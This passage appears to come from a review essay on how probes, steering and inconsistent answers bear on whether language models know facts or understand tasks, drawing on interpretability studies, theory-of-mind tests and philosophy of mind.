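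On 7–9% of questions, depending on how strictly Gekhman and colleagues counted, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. An answer with a probability of just 0.3% would appear at least once in 1,000 samples about 95% of the time, so the model was extremely unlikely to produce these answers. The probe was trained on right answers from greedy decoding and wrong ones sampled at high temperature, so it could have learned to favour likely answers, but it could not have found the true answers that way because that preference would have ranked them lower.

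A different wording of the question might have produced the answer for some of these facts. The definition of *K* covers all wordings, but the experiment used only one because sampling and grading so many answers was expensive.

The practical benefit was small. Greedy decoding got 21.2% of the questions right, and choosing the sample that the probe ranked highest got 23.7%. At least one sample was right on 44.3% of questions, so the probe often missed a right answer among the samples. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of those right answers were guesses. When they added the missing true answers to the samples, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't add it.

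### Predicting variation from a single answer

A probe can also predict how much a model's answers would vary. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each training question, computed their semantic entropy, and labelled it high or low. They then trained a probe to predict the label from the hidden state of one greedy answer. Training requires no answer key, and the trained probe works without extra samples.

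The probes separated high from low entropy with an AUROC of 0.7–0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did nearly as well using the hidden state at the end of the question, so how much the answers will vary can often be predicted before the model samples its first token.

Some of the highest scores may reflect probes recognising the type of question, because one dataset contained many yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers. To check that the probes measured more than this, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B passages containing the answers to trivia questions. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had not been trained on such passages.

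These probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness when the types of question were familiar. On new datasets they scored 2–11 points higher on average, but still lower than methods that draw ten samples. Kossen and colleagues also found that hidden states predicted entropy better than correctness. They suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model, while correctness depends on the outside world. There is no reason to expect these probes, or semantic entropy itself, to flag an error that the model makes consistently.

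### Steering a model towards the right answer

Steering changes a hidden state while the model runs. If this corrects a wrong answer, the model probably had the information it needed. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) used steering to check whether they had correctly separated errors on known facts from errors on unknown ones.

The researchers first asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5. They labelled a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none was. They left out the 3–5% of questions with mixed results.

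Next, the researchers put the known questions into new prompts. Some prompts asked for accuracy, some imitated a hesitant user, and some described students who needed only a pass mark. The models got 4–14% of these questions wrong. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses. These are all variable errors, because the researchers selected only errors that changed with the prompt.

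To steer a model, Simhi and colleagues averaged its internal activity over right answers (*F*) and over wrong answers (*H*), then added a multiple of the difference to its activity on new questions:

$$E'=E+\alpha(F-H)$$

*E* is the original activity and α sets the strength of the change. The steering changes activity at 48 attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between tokens. These were the heads whose activity best separated right from wrong answers. Steering corrected up to 22% of errors on known facts and less than 8% of errors on unknown facts.

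The difference supports their labels, but steering still failed on about four-fifths of the errors that the models could avoid with another prompt. A failed correction is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the fact. The few successes on "unknown" facts may involve facts that the models knew but did not produce in six attempts. Both the re-elicitation test and Gekhman and colleagues' 1,000 samples suggest that such facts exist.

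Steering may also add information. The researchers calculate the change from labelled answers, so it could make the model's guesses more accurate by shifting it towards the kinds of answer that are usually right. The change is unlikely to supply hundreds of separate facts, because it is the same for every question and the test questions were new.

### Confident errors on known facts

A model may give a wrong answer with high probability even when it can give the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors using two kinds of prompt, one written as if by a child and one about students taking a test. *HACK* repeated the search with 56 more natural prompts.

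Both papers measure certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the probabilities of the top two tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, the researchers chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each. A wrong answer on the certain side of the cut-off counts as a confident error. In the first paper, 10–40% of errors on known facts were confident. In *HACK*, the range was 9–43%, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure.

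For Mistral-7B with the child's prompt, the cut-off for "certain" was a first-token probability of 0.5, so an answer only slightly more likely than all the alternatives combined would count. But about 20% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.9, while about 20% of the errors from the version without instruction tuning had a probability of at least 0.5. Instruction tuning thus seems to make confident errors more common, which fits the loss of calibration that OpenAI measured in GPT-4. Gemma-2-27B was about as confident in its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more so.

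The label "known" also covers a range of reliability. A model that gives the right answer 90% of the time at temperature 0.5 has a 59% chance of getting all five samples right. The models probably retrieved some of the facts labelled as known less reliably than six right answers suggest.

*HACK* found that confident errors were more consistent across prompts than other hallucinations. It compared the sets of questions that produced confident errors under two kinds of prompt, and measured their overlap as the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the overlap was 26–41% with certainty measured by token probability, compared with 5–14% for random sets of the same number of errors. With semantic entropy, the overlap was 13–27%, compared with 4–10% for random sets.

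Simhi and colleagues take a result like this as evidence that confident errors are more than noise. The comparison supports that, although some of the overlap could come from the questions themselves, because a question with few plausible answers tends to produce high probabilities under any prompt. The overlap was at most 41%, so at least 59% of the questions with a confident error had one under only one of the two kinds of prompt. Rewording the question can therefore expose many errors that repeated sampling would miss.

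Methods that reject uncertain answers did badly on confident errors, and probes did better. A probe that Simhi and colleagues trained on extra examples of confident errors did best, but it improved on existing methods by only 1–5%.

### Does a probe detect truth or recall?

A probe might separate right from wrong answers by detecting whether the model is recalling something about the subject, true or false. Cheang, Chan and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) by dividing errors into two groups. An associated error draws on a strong link with the subject. For example, a model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city often mentioned with him. An unassociated error is closer to a blind guess, such as a wrong birthplace for someone the model has hardly encountered.

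The researchers sorted the errors by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer. They counted an error as associated if this changed the answer probabilities more than it did for the average right answer. Llama-3-8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones on 12,293 facts.

| Detector, Llama-3-8B | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
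|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Associated errors made up 14% of answers about the most popular group of subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular group. For these errors, the model concentrated its probability on a few options, so repeated samples would often agree. Cheang and colleagues found that consistency-based methods also had trouble detecting them.

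Part of this result is expected, because the sorting method selects errors that depend on the subject about as much as right answers do. Still, a probe that detected truth itself should have separated the two groups. The probe's score of 0.69 means it may have picked up some information about truth. Gekhman and colleagues' results also suggest that their probe detected more than whether a subject was familiar, since it ranked different answers about the same subject.

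Probes also often fail on new tasks. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, it rarely did better than reading the token scores. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two tests of factual recall. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that information about factual truth appears in earlier layers than information about arithmetic, and that instructions in the prompt change what a probe learns. When judging a statement required counting more than two items, a probe trained on other statements did no better than chance.

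Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none that read hidden states used a model with more than 70 billion. Probing and steering require access to a model's internals, which companies do not give outsiders for their leading models, so it is unclear how much correct information those models fail to express.

### Separating a judgement from its expression

A model can contradict itself because it fails to match its reply to the way a question is asked. Suppose it answers "Yes" when asked whether a solution is correct, and "Yes" when asked whether the same solution is incorrect. It may have assessed the solution differently each time, or it may have made the same assessment and failed to reverse its reply.

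Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, found evidence for the second explanation. They first trained a probe on hidden states from the ordinary question "Is the proposed answer correct?" They then compared a model's hidden states for the same content under different instructions, such as replying with "A" or "B" instead of "Yes" or "No". Since the content was the same, the differences came from the instructions. Most of these differences lay along a small number of directions, typically eight. The researchers removed those directions from the probe:

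$$w'=(I-EE^{\top})\,w$$

The columns of *E* are the directions, *I* is the identity matrix and *w* is the original probe. Changes along those directions do not affect the output of the resulting probe, *w′*.

The table gives the probe's AUROC for judging whether an answer is correct, whether one statement follows from another, and whether a response is safe. Each test used negated questions of a kind that had not been used to find the directions for that task.

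| Negated question about | Original probe | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.650 | 0.802 |
| Whether a statement follows | 0.504 | 0.827 |
| Safety | 0.480 | 0.891 |

The original probe had scored 0.815 on the ordinary correctness question, so removing the instruction-related directions recovered almost all of the loss. The removal was bound to make the probe more stable, but it could have left the probe unable to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Removing random directions instead did not help.

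To examine contradictions directly, Jang and colleagues retrained the probe to predict a model's own replies to the ordinary question. They then applied it to hidden states from the negated question, with the directions removed. When the model's two replies implied opposite assessments, the probe still predicted the reply to the ordinary question with an AUROC of 0.953.

The problem arose in the later layers. Halfway through the layers, the original probe scored about 0.78 on both the ordinary and the negated question. Nine-tenths of the way through, it scored 0.813 on the ordinary question and 0.632 on the negated one.

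Jang and colleagues also checked whether the models used the information that the probe detected. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden states in a middle layer made the models more likely to reply that the answer was correct, while adding random directions had almost no effect. This is better evidence that the models use the information than the probe's accuracy alone, though they say it does not show how the models compute their replies.

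When models with 7 to 32 billion parameters make yes-or-no judgements, their incoherent replies can therefore come from a single stable assessment. That assessment may still be wrong, since even the corrected probe was far from perfect at predicting which answers were right. Even if its assessment of the content is sound, a model that cannot reliably answer a negated question still has a weakness.

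## What outputs alone can show about understanding

Most people who use a language model see only its answers, so they have to judge its understanding much as a teacher judges a student's. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a tutor who concludes that a student has learned arithmetic because the student does well on tests. But when other instructors set the tests, the student scores no better than chance, and the tutor starts to suspect that the student cheated or memorised the answers to reused questions.

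Grzankowski and colleagues call the same reasoning about language models the "robustness strategy":

1. If a model has a capacity, it should perform robustly on any type of task for which that capacity is enough.
2. The model fails on a task of this type.
3. Confidence that the model has the capacity should therefore fall, because the capacity is no longer the best explanation of the model's successes.

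Inconsistent answers can establish the second premise without an answer key, because when a question has only one right answer, two different answers can't both be right.

Proving that the model does not understand would require the first premise to hold without exception. It has exceptions among people, since accountants sometimes add up a column wrongly. The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion, and only if a missing capacity explains the failure better than anything else does.

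The first premise also requires deciding what the capacity includes. Grzankowski and colleagues use belief as an example. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If that discomfort is part of belief, a model that feels none has no beliefs, but if making simple assertions is enough, even a crude chatbot has them. "Understanding arithmetic" is just as flexible, because it may or may not include adding 20-digit numbers without paper.

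### Two studies that draw the inference

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe and want. A standard test of it in children uses a container with a misleading label. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on versions of a story in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the original story, Sam can't see inside the bag, so she should believe the label. Ullman changed the story so that she should no longer believe it, then measured how GPT-3.5 completed the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of".

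| Version of the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| Original | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would think the cat was in the basket. When Ullman asked where Mark would think it was, GPT-3.5 wrongly assigned "basket" a probability of 99%.

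Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average score. Suppose a machine answers 100 questions such as 3 × 7 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. It scores above 99%, but it probably memorised the small products without learning to multiply.

The comparison is fair, but most of these errors are not inconsistencies. GPT-3.5's answer stayed the same when it should have changed, so looking only for unstable answers would have missed the problem. The transparent bag did produce an inconsistency. GPT-3.5 had just implied that Sam believed the bag held chocolate, but in a sentence about her delight at finding the bag, it completed "She loves eating" with "popcorn" (58%) more often than "chocolate" (36%). When the prompt contained an accidental extra space, "chocolate" was more common, at 53% to 39%.

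Ullman concluded that GPT-3.5 probably had no theory of mind, but thought later models might pass these tests. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and beat them at recognising irony. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models now match people on many theory-of-mind tests, but that simple changes to the tests still cause failures.

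Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, rely more directly on inconsistency. They had seven models, with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, classify sentences from medical abstracts as describing a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. Accuracy ranged from 17.5% to 32.8%, where guessing would give 25%. It was no better on sentences that had been in the models' training data.

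Six of the models assigned probabilities to the four labels that correlated only weakly (below 0.2) across paraphrases of the same sentence. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues conclude that the models treat equivalent sentences as unrelated and lack robust causal understanding.

The low accuracy supports this conclusion better than the inconsistency does. Four of the six models spread their probability almost evenly over the labels, so the small differences among labels that could be compared across paraphrases were probably mostly noise. Qwen-7B was far more consistent, with a correlation above 0.7, and was usually more than 95% confident, but it was wrong two-thirds of the time.

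The study also found that models chose the same wrong label for most paraphrases on 60–75% of questions. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that they treated the paraphrases as unrelated. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues attribute these stable errors to ambiguous questions, but a model biased towards one label would produce them too. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models never learned the causal patterns or learned them but could not apply them.

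### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, which includes the slips they make when they talk. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied the distinction to machines, to help tell whether a failure reflects a deep difference from people or only a superficial one.

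Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence without assuming that a machine has knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or badly despite competence because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily accept the first possibility for language models but rarely consider the second.

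Miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry" is a well-known example. A model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the resulting error to a limit of perception. But a model can still work out the letters. DeepSeek-R1 counted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" correctly by spelling the word out first. The encoding can therefore explain why a quick answer is wrong, but not why a model that could spell out the word fails to do so.

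A model may also fail because it has too little computation for the task. Millière and Rathkopf describe Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few rounds of processing but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more rounds, although the model and the question were the same.

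Two processes inside the model may also interfere with each other. Researchers trained small transformers on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Partway through training, the models had a general method for adding, but they still got new sums wrong because memorised answers interfered. Their scores improved once further training removed the memorised answers.

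Comparisons with people can also be unfair. In one study, people outperformed language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When a later study put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the related mistake of judging machines against an exaggerated idea of what people can do.

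### When people make the same mistake

In the Moses illusion, people say that Moses took two animals of each kind on the ark, though they know it was Noah. Early and smaller language models often made the same mistake.

Grzankowski and colleagues compare it with an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash that injures his son, and the surgeon about to operate on the boy says, "that boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models reliably gave this answer, even when the surgeon was explicitly a man or the parent who died was explicitly the mother. In both cases, a familiar question seems to trigger a familiar answer before the details have any effect.

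People also produce something like hallucinations in memory experiments. After studying a list such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", many confidently remember seeing "sleep", which was not on it. Nobody concludes from this that they have no memory or cannot reason, and Grzankowski and colleagues argue that similar errors in a language model don't rule out reasoning either.

These parallels show that a system can have a capacity and still fail in a predictable way, but not that a particular model has the capacity. We credit people who fall for the Moses question with knowing the story because they answer "Noah" when asked who built the ark. A model should have to pass the same kind of follow-up. How often the error occurs also matters, and Grzankowski and colleagues accept that people may be less vulnerable than models to the altered surgeon riddle.

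### Which excuses can be tested

If right answers count as evidence that a model is competent and wrong answers are always excused, no result could count against the claim that it is competent. Millière and Buckner (2024) raise this problem in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* and say that attributing errors to performance limits requires independent evidence. Without it, the explanation only protects a theory from results that contradict it. They add that researchers rarely supply such evidence, even when they study people.

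*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) tested an excuse of this kind. In its stories, a transparent container of ice cream is labeled "jam". Anna reads the label and is delighted, and the model must say which of the two she loves eating. Pi and colleagues suspected that the models could reason about Anna's belief but missed an earlier step, such as inferring that she would see the ice cream. They added the possible missing steps to the story one at a time. Each model answered each of 14 stories 20 times at temperature 1.

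| What the story adds | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| Anna looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| Anna looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| Anna looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| Anna looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Guessing between the two foods would give 50%, so GPT-4's original 20% reflects a strong tendency to follow the label. Its score rose to 90% when the story stated that Anna recognised the contents. Adding a sentence of the same length about the label, or another reference to Anna's thoughts, helped much less (last two rows), which rules out some simpler explanations for the improvement.

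The excuse is partly right for GPT-4, which could draw the correct conclusion once it had the missing step, so it was doing more than matching the story to a familiar one. But as Pi and colleagues point out, knowing that people usually recognise what they look at is itself part of theory of mind. The added sentence identifies what GPT-4 failed to infer, but doesn't show that the model could infer it unaided. For GPT-3.5, the same sentence only raised the score to about chance, so the excuse largely fails for that model.

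Other excuses also make predictions that researchers can check:

| Excuse | Test | Evidence against the excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens obscure the letters | Put a space between the letters | The model still miscounts |
| The model had no room to work | Let it reason before answering | It still fails |
| The answer format is the problem | Give examples, or compare the probabilities of the answers | It still prefers the wrong answer |
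| A familiar riddle triggers a stock answer | Tell the same problem with a new setting | It still fails |
| The question is ambiguous | Ask people | They agree on one answer |

Such a test could settle a current dispute over whether language models have a general ability to reason by analogy. The models can solve letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" but do worse when the puzzle uses a scrambled alphabet. Some researchers conclude that the models lack the general ability. Others reply that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models do badly. If the reply is right, a model with a counting tool should do about as well on the scrambled version as on the ordinary one.

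The excuse that some other prompt would have worked is much harder to test, because there is always another prompt to try. A researcher can test it only by stating in advance which prompts count and how often the model must succeed on them. Millière and Rathkopf say the most direct check is to look inside the model, for example with the probes and steering described in "Evidence from inside the model", but few outsiders can do this with the leading models.

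### Block's machine

Inferring understanding from consistently good answers is also problematic. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one side's replies are sensible. At each turn, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line.

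The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a person who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The person seems to play brilliantly but doesn't think of any of the moves.

Block also describes a version that stores one reply for each point in a conversation. Unlike the random version, it never answers the same question differently on different runs. Neither version understands more than the other, so variation between runs is not evidence about understanding in this case. The programmers could also store matching replies to every paraphrase of a question, which would make the machine consistent across wordings.

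One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block estimates, using a deliberately arbitrary figure for the number of meaningful sentences, that an hour's conversation would require about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly. *Behaviorism and psychologism: Why Block's argument against behaviorism is unsound* objects instead that the fault lies in how the machine uses language, not in its internal processes.

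Block's machine would meet the working definition of understanding in "What counts as inconsistency, hallucination and understanding". That definition requires something inside the system that gives right answers across a stated range of cases, and an enormous table would do that. Anyone who shares Block's view has to add a condition about how the system produces its answers. Ullman adds one, arguing that even a model that passed every theory-of-mind test might not have theory of mind, just as a recorded "have a nice day" is not a real greeting. The condition need not require a machine to work as people do. Block accepts that Martians with very different minds could be intelligent, and Millière and Rathkopf argue that a general method of addition would count as competence even if no person used it.

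A real model couldn't add ten-digit numbers by looking up every answer in a table, because there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of them, far more than any model could store. If a model adds randomly chosen pairs correctly, it must be calculating the answers in some way. Consistent success on a large and unpredictable range of cases is therefore good evidence against pure lookup, though it doesn't show what method the model uses.

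Many possibilities lie between a table and a general method. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes "approximate retrieval", in which a model works out an answer from similar examples in its training data. Van Duijn and colleagues cite research that found language models doing arithmetic with a collection of narrow rules that each handle one numerical pattern. Such a system could pass many tests and still fail wherever none of its rules applies.

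### Knowledge and luck

Someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right gets the correct time, but few people would say that they know it. Many philosophers explain this by saying that a person who knows something could not easily have been wrong about it, which they call the safety condition. The person with the stopped clock fails this condition because they would have been wrong if they had looked ten minutes later.

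Repeating or rewording a question tests whether a right answer could easily have been wrong. In the 60/40 Sotorasib example, even when the model gives the right letter, another draw could easily have produced the wrong one, so the right answer doesn't count as knowledge under the safety condition.

With greedy decoding, the same model would be right on every run unless a different wording changed its ranking of the two letters. Whether it then counts as knowing depends on which changes count as minor. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines robust behaviour as behaviour that stays the same under minor changes in conditions, including changes that never occur. A test can cover only some of these changes. If a model answers 20 randomly chosen wordings correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

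Safety isn't enough for knowledge. The program that always answers "01-01" will be right about a person born on 1 January on every run and for every wording of the question, but it knows nothing about that person. One can find this out only by asking it about other people.

It's less clear whether knowledge always requires safety. A person who knows a phone number may still misdial it one time in ten. A model can likewise pass Calderon and colleagues' test of whether it knows a fact without being right every time. That standard suits a developer who wants to find out what a model has stored, but a doctor who will rely on a single answer needs the stricter standard of safety.

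Robustness also doesn't guarantee success. Yetman gives the example of someone who has an accurate map but always lines it up with the compass backwards, and so gets lost every time. A persistent error can likewise come from a model that has the right information but misuses it.

### Degrees of understanding

The evidence often suggests that a model has a capacity only in part, whereas the robustness argument treats a capacity as something a model either has or lacks. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 had to decode sentences written in a simple code. Using the same decoding rule throughout, it got 51% right when the decoded sentence was a likely piece of English and 13% right when it was an unlikely one. GPT-4 had not mastered the rule, or it would have done equally well on both, but it had some grasp of it, or it would have got almost none of the unlikely sentences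 right. Reasoning models do much better on such tasks, but their accuracy still depends on how likely the answer is.

Van Duijn and colleagues suggest two senses in which a language model can have an internal model of the world. In the weak sense, researchers can read the state of the world from the numbers inside the language model. In the strong sense, the internal model must also be coherent, affect what the language model does, and work in new situations. Outputs can provide evidence about whether the internal model is coherent and works in new situations, but they can't show whether a language model stores information about the state of the world that it never uses.

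If understanding comes in degrees, a wrong or changed answer may show only that the model handles fewer cases, or handles them less reliably, than it seemed to. This view fits the fragmented decision regions and misapplied definitions in "Changing the task slightly" better than an all-or-nothing verdict does. A yes-or-no judgment about understanding then needs a threshold, such as right answers on 95% of a stated range of cases.

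### How much one changed answer should count

Once there is a threshold, probability theory gives the effect of a changed answer. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the model understands the task. Let *a* be the chance that its answer changes if it does understand, and *b* the chance if it does not. After one change, the probability of understanding is

$$P(\text{understands}\mid\text{change})=\frac{p\,a}{p\,a+(1-p)\,b}$$

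Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model understands, and that its answers change in 80% of cases when it doesn't understand and 20% of cases when it does. In 100 cases of each kind, there would be 80 changes without understanding and 20 with it, so one observed change leaves a 20% chance that the model understands. If answers instead change in 60% of cases when it understands, the chance is 60 out of 140, or 43%, which is not far from the original 50%.

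| Changes with understanding | Changes without | Chance of understanding after a change | After no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 60% | 80% | 43% | 67% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 0.6% | 97% | 45% |

In the second row, a stable answer is stronger evidence for understanding than a changed answer is against it. In the last row, a changed answer makes understanding more likely. The 0.6% is the rate of changed answers for Bloom-7.1B on one of Ganesh and colleagues' true-or-false tests, where it did no better than chance. The rate was 100% for GPT-J on another such test, where it was also close to chance. A model that lacks understanding can therefore have almost any rate of changed answers, depending on the model and the test.

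The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who was 90% sure that a model understood would still be 69% sure after a change if the rates in the first row applied, and 87% sure if those in the second row did.

Several changed answers are stronger evidence against understanding than one if they are independent. Starting from even odds, three independent changes reduce the chance that the model understands to 1.5% with the rates in the first row and 30% with those in the second. But miscounts of the letters in three words may all have the same cause, such as the way the model receives letters, in which case they are only slightly stronger evidence than one miscount.

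The number of attempts matters just as much. Suppose each rewording changes the answer 5% of the time if the model understands and 30% of the time if it doesn't. If a researcher tries one rewording and the answer changes, the chance that the model understands falls from 50% to 14%. If the researcher tries 20 and reports only that at least one changed the answer, the chance falls only to 39%, because even a model that understands would change its answer at least once 64% of the time. A published failure is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how many attempts they made. Ullman mentions trying more stories than the paper describes.

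Researchers could estimate how often answers change when the test-taker understands the task by giving the same test to people who have the ability in question, or to small models in which they have already found a general method. They could estimate how often answers change without understanding by testing models that never saw the relevant material in training. Neither Ullman nor Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues report results for people on their tests. Pi and colleagues note that people also did relatively badly on the transparent-container task, so failure on it may be fairly common even among those who have theory of mind. Until someone measures both rates for a particular test, a changed answer can show that the model was wrong at least once, but not how much the change lowers the probability that it understands the task.
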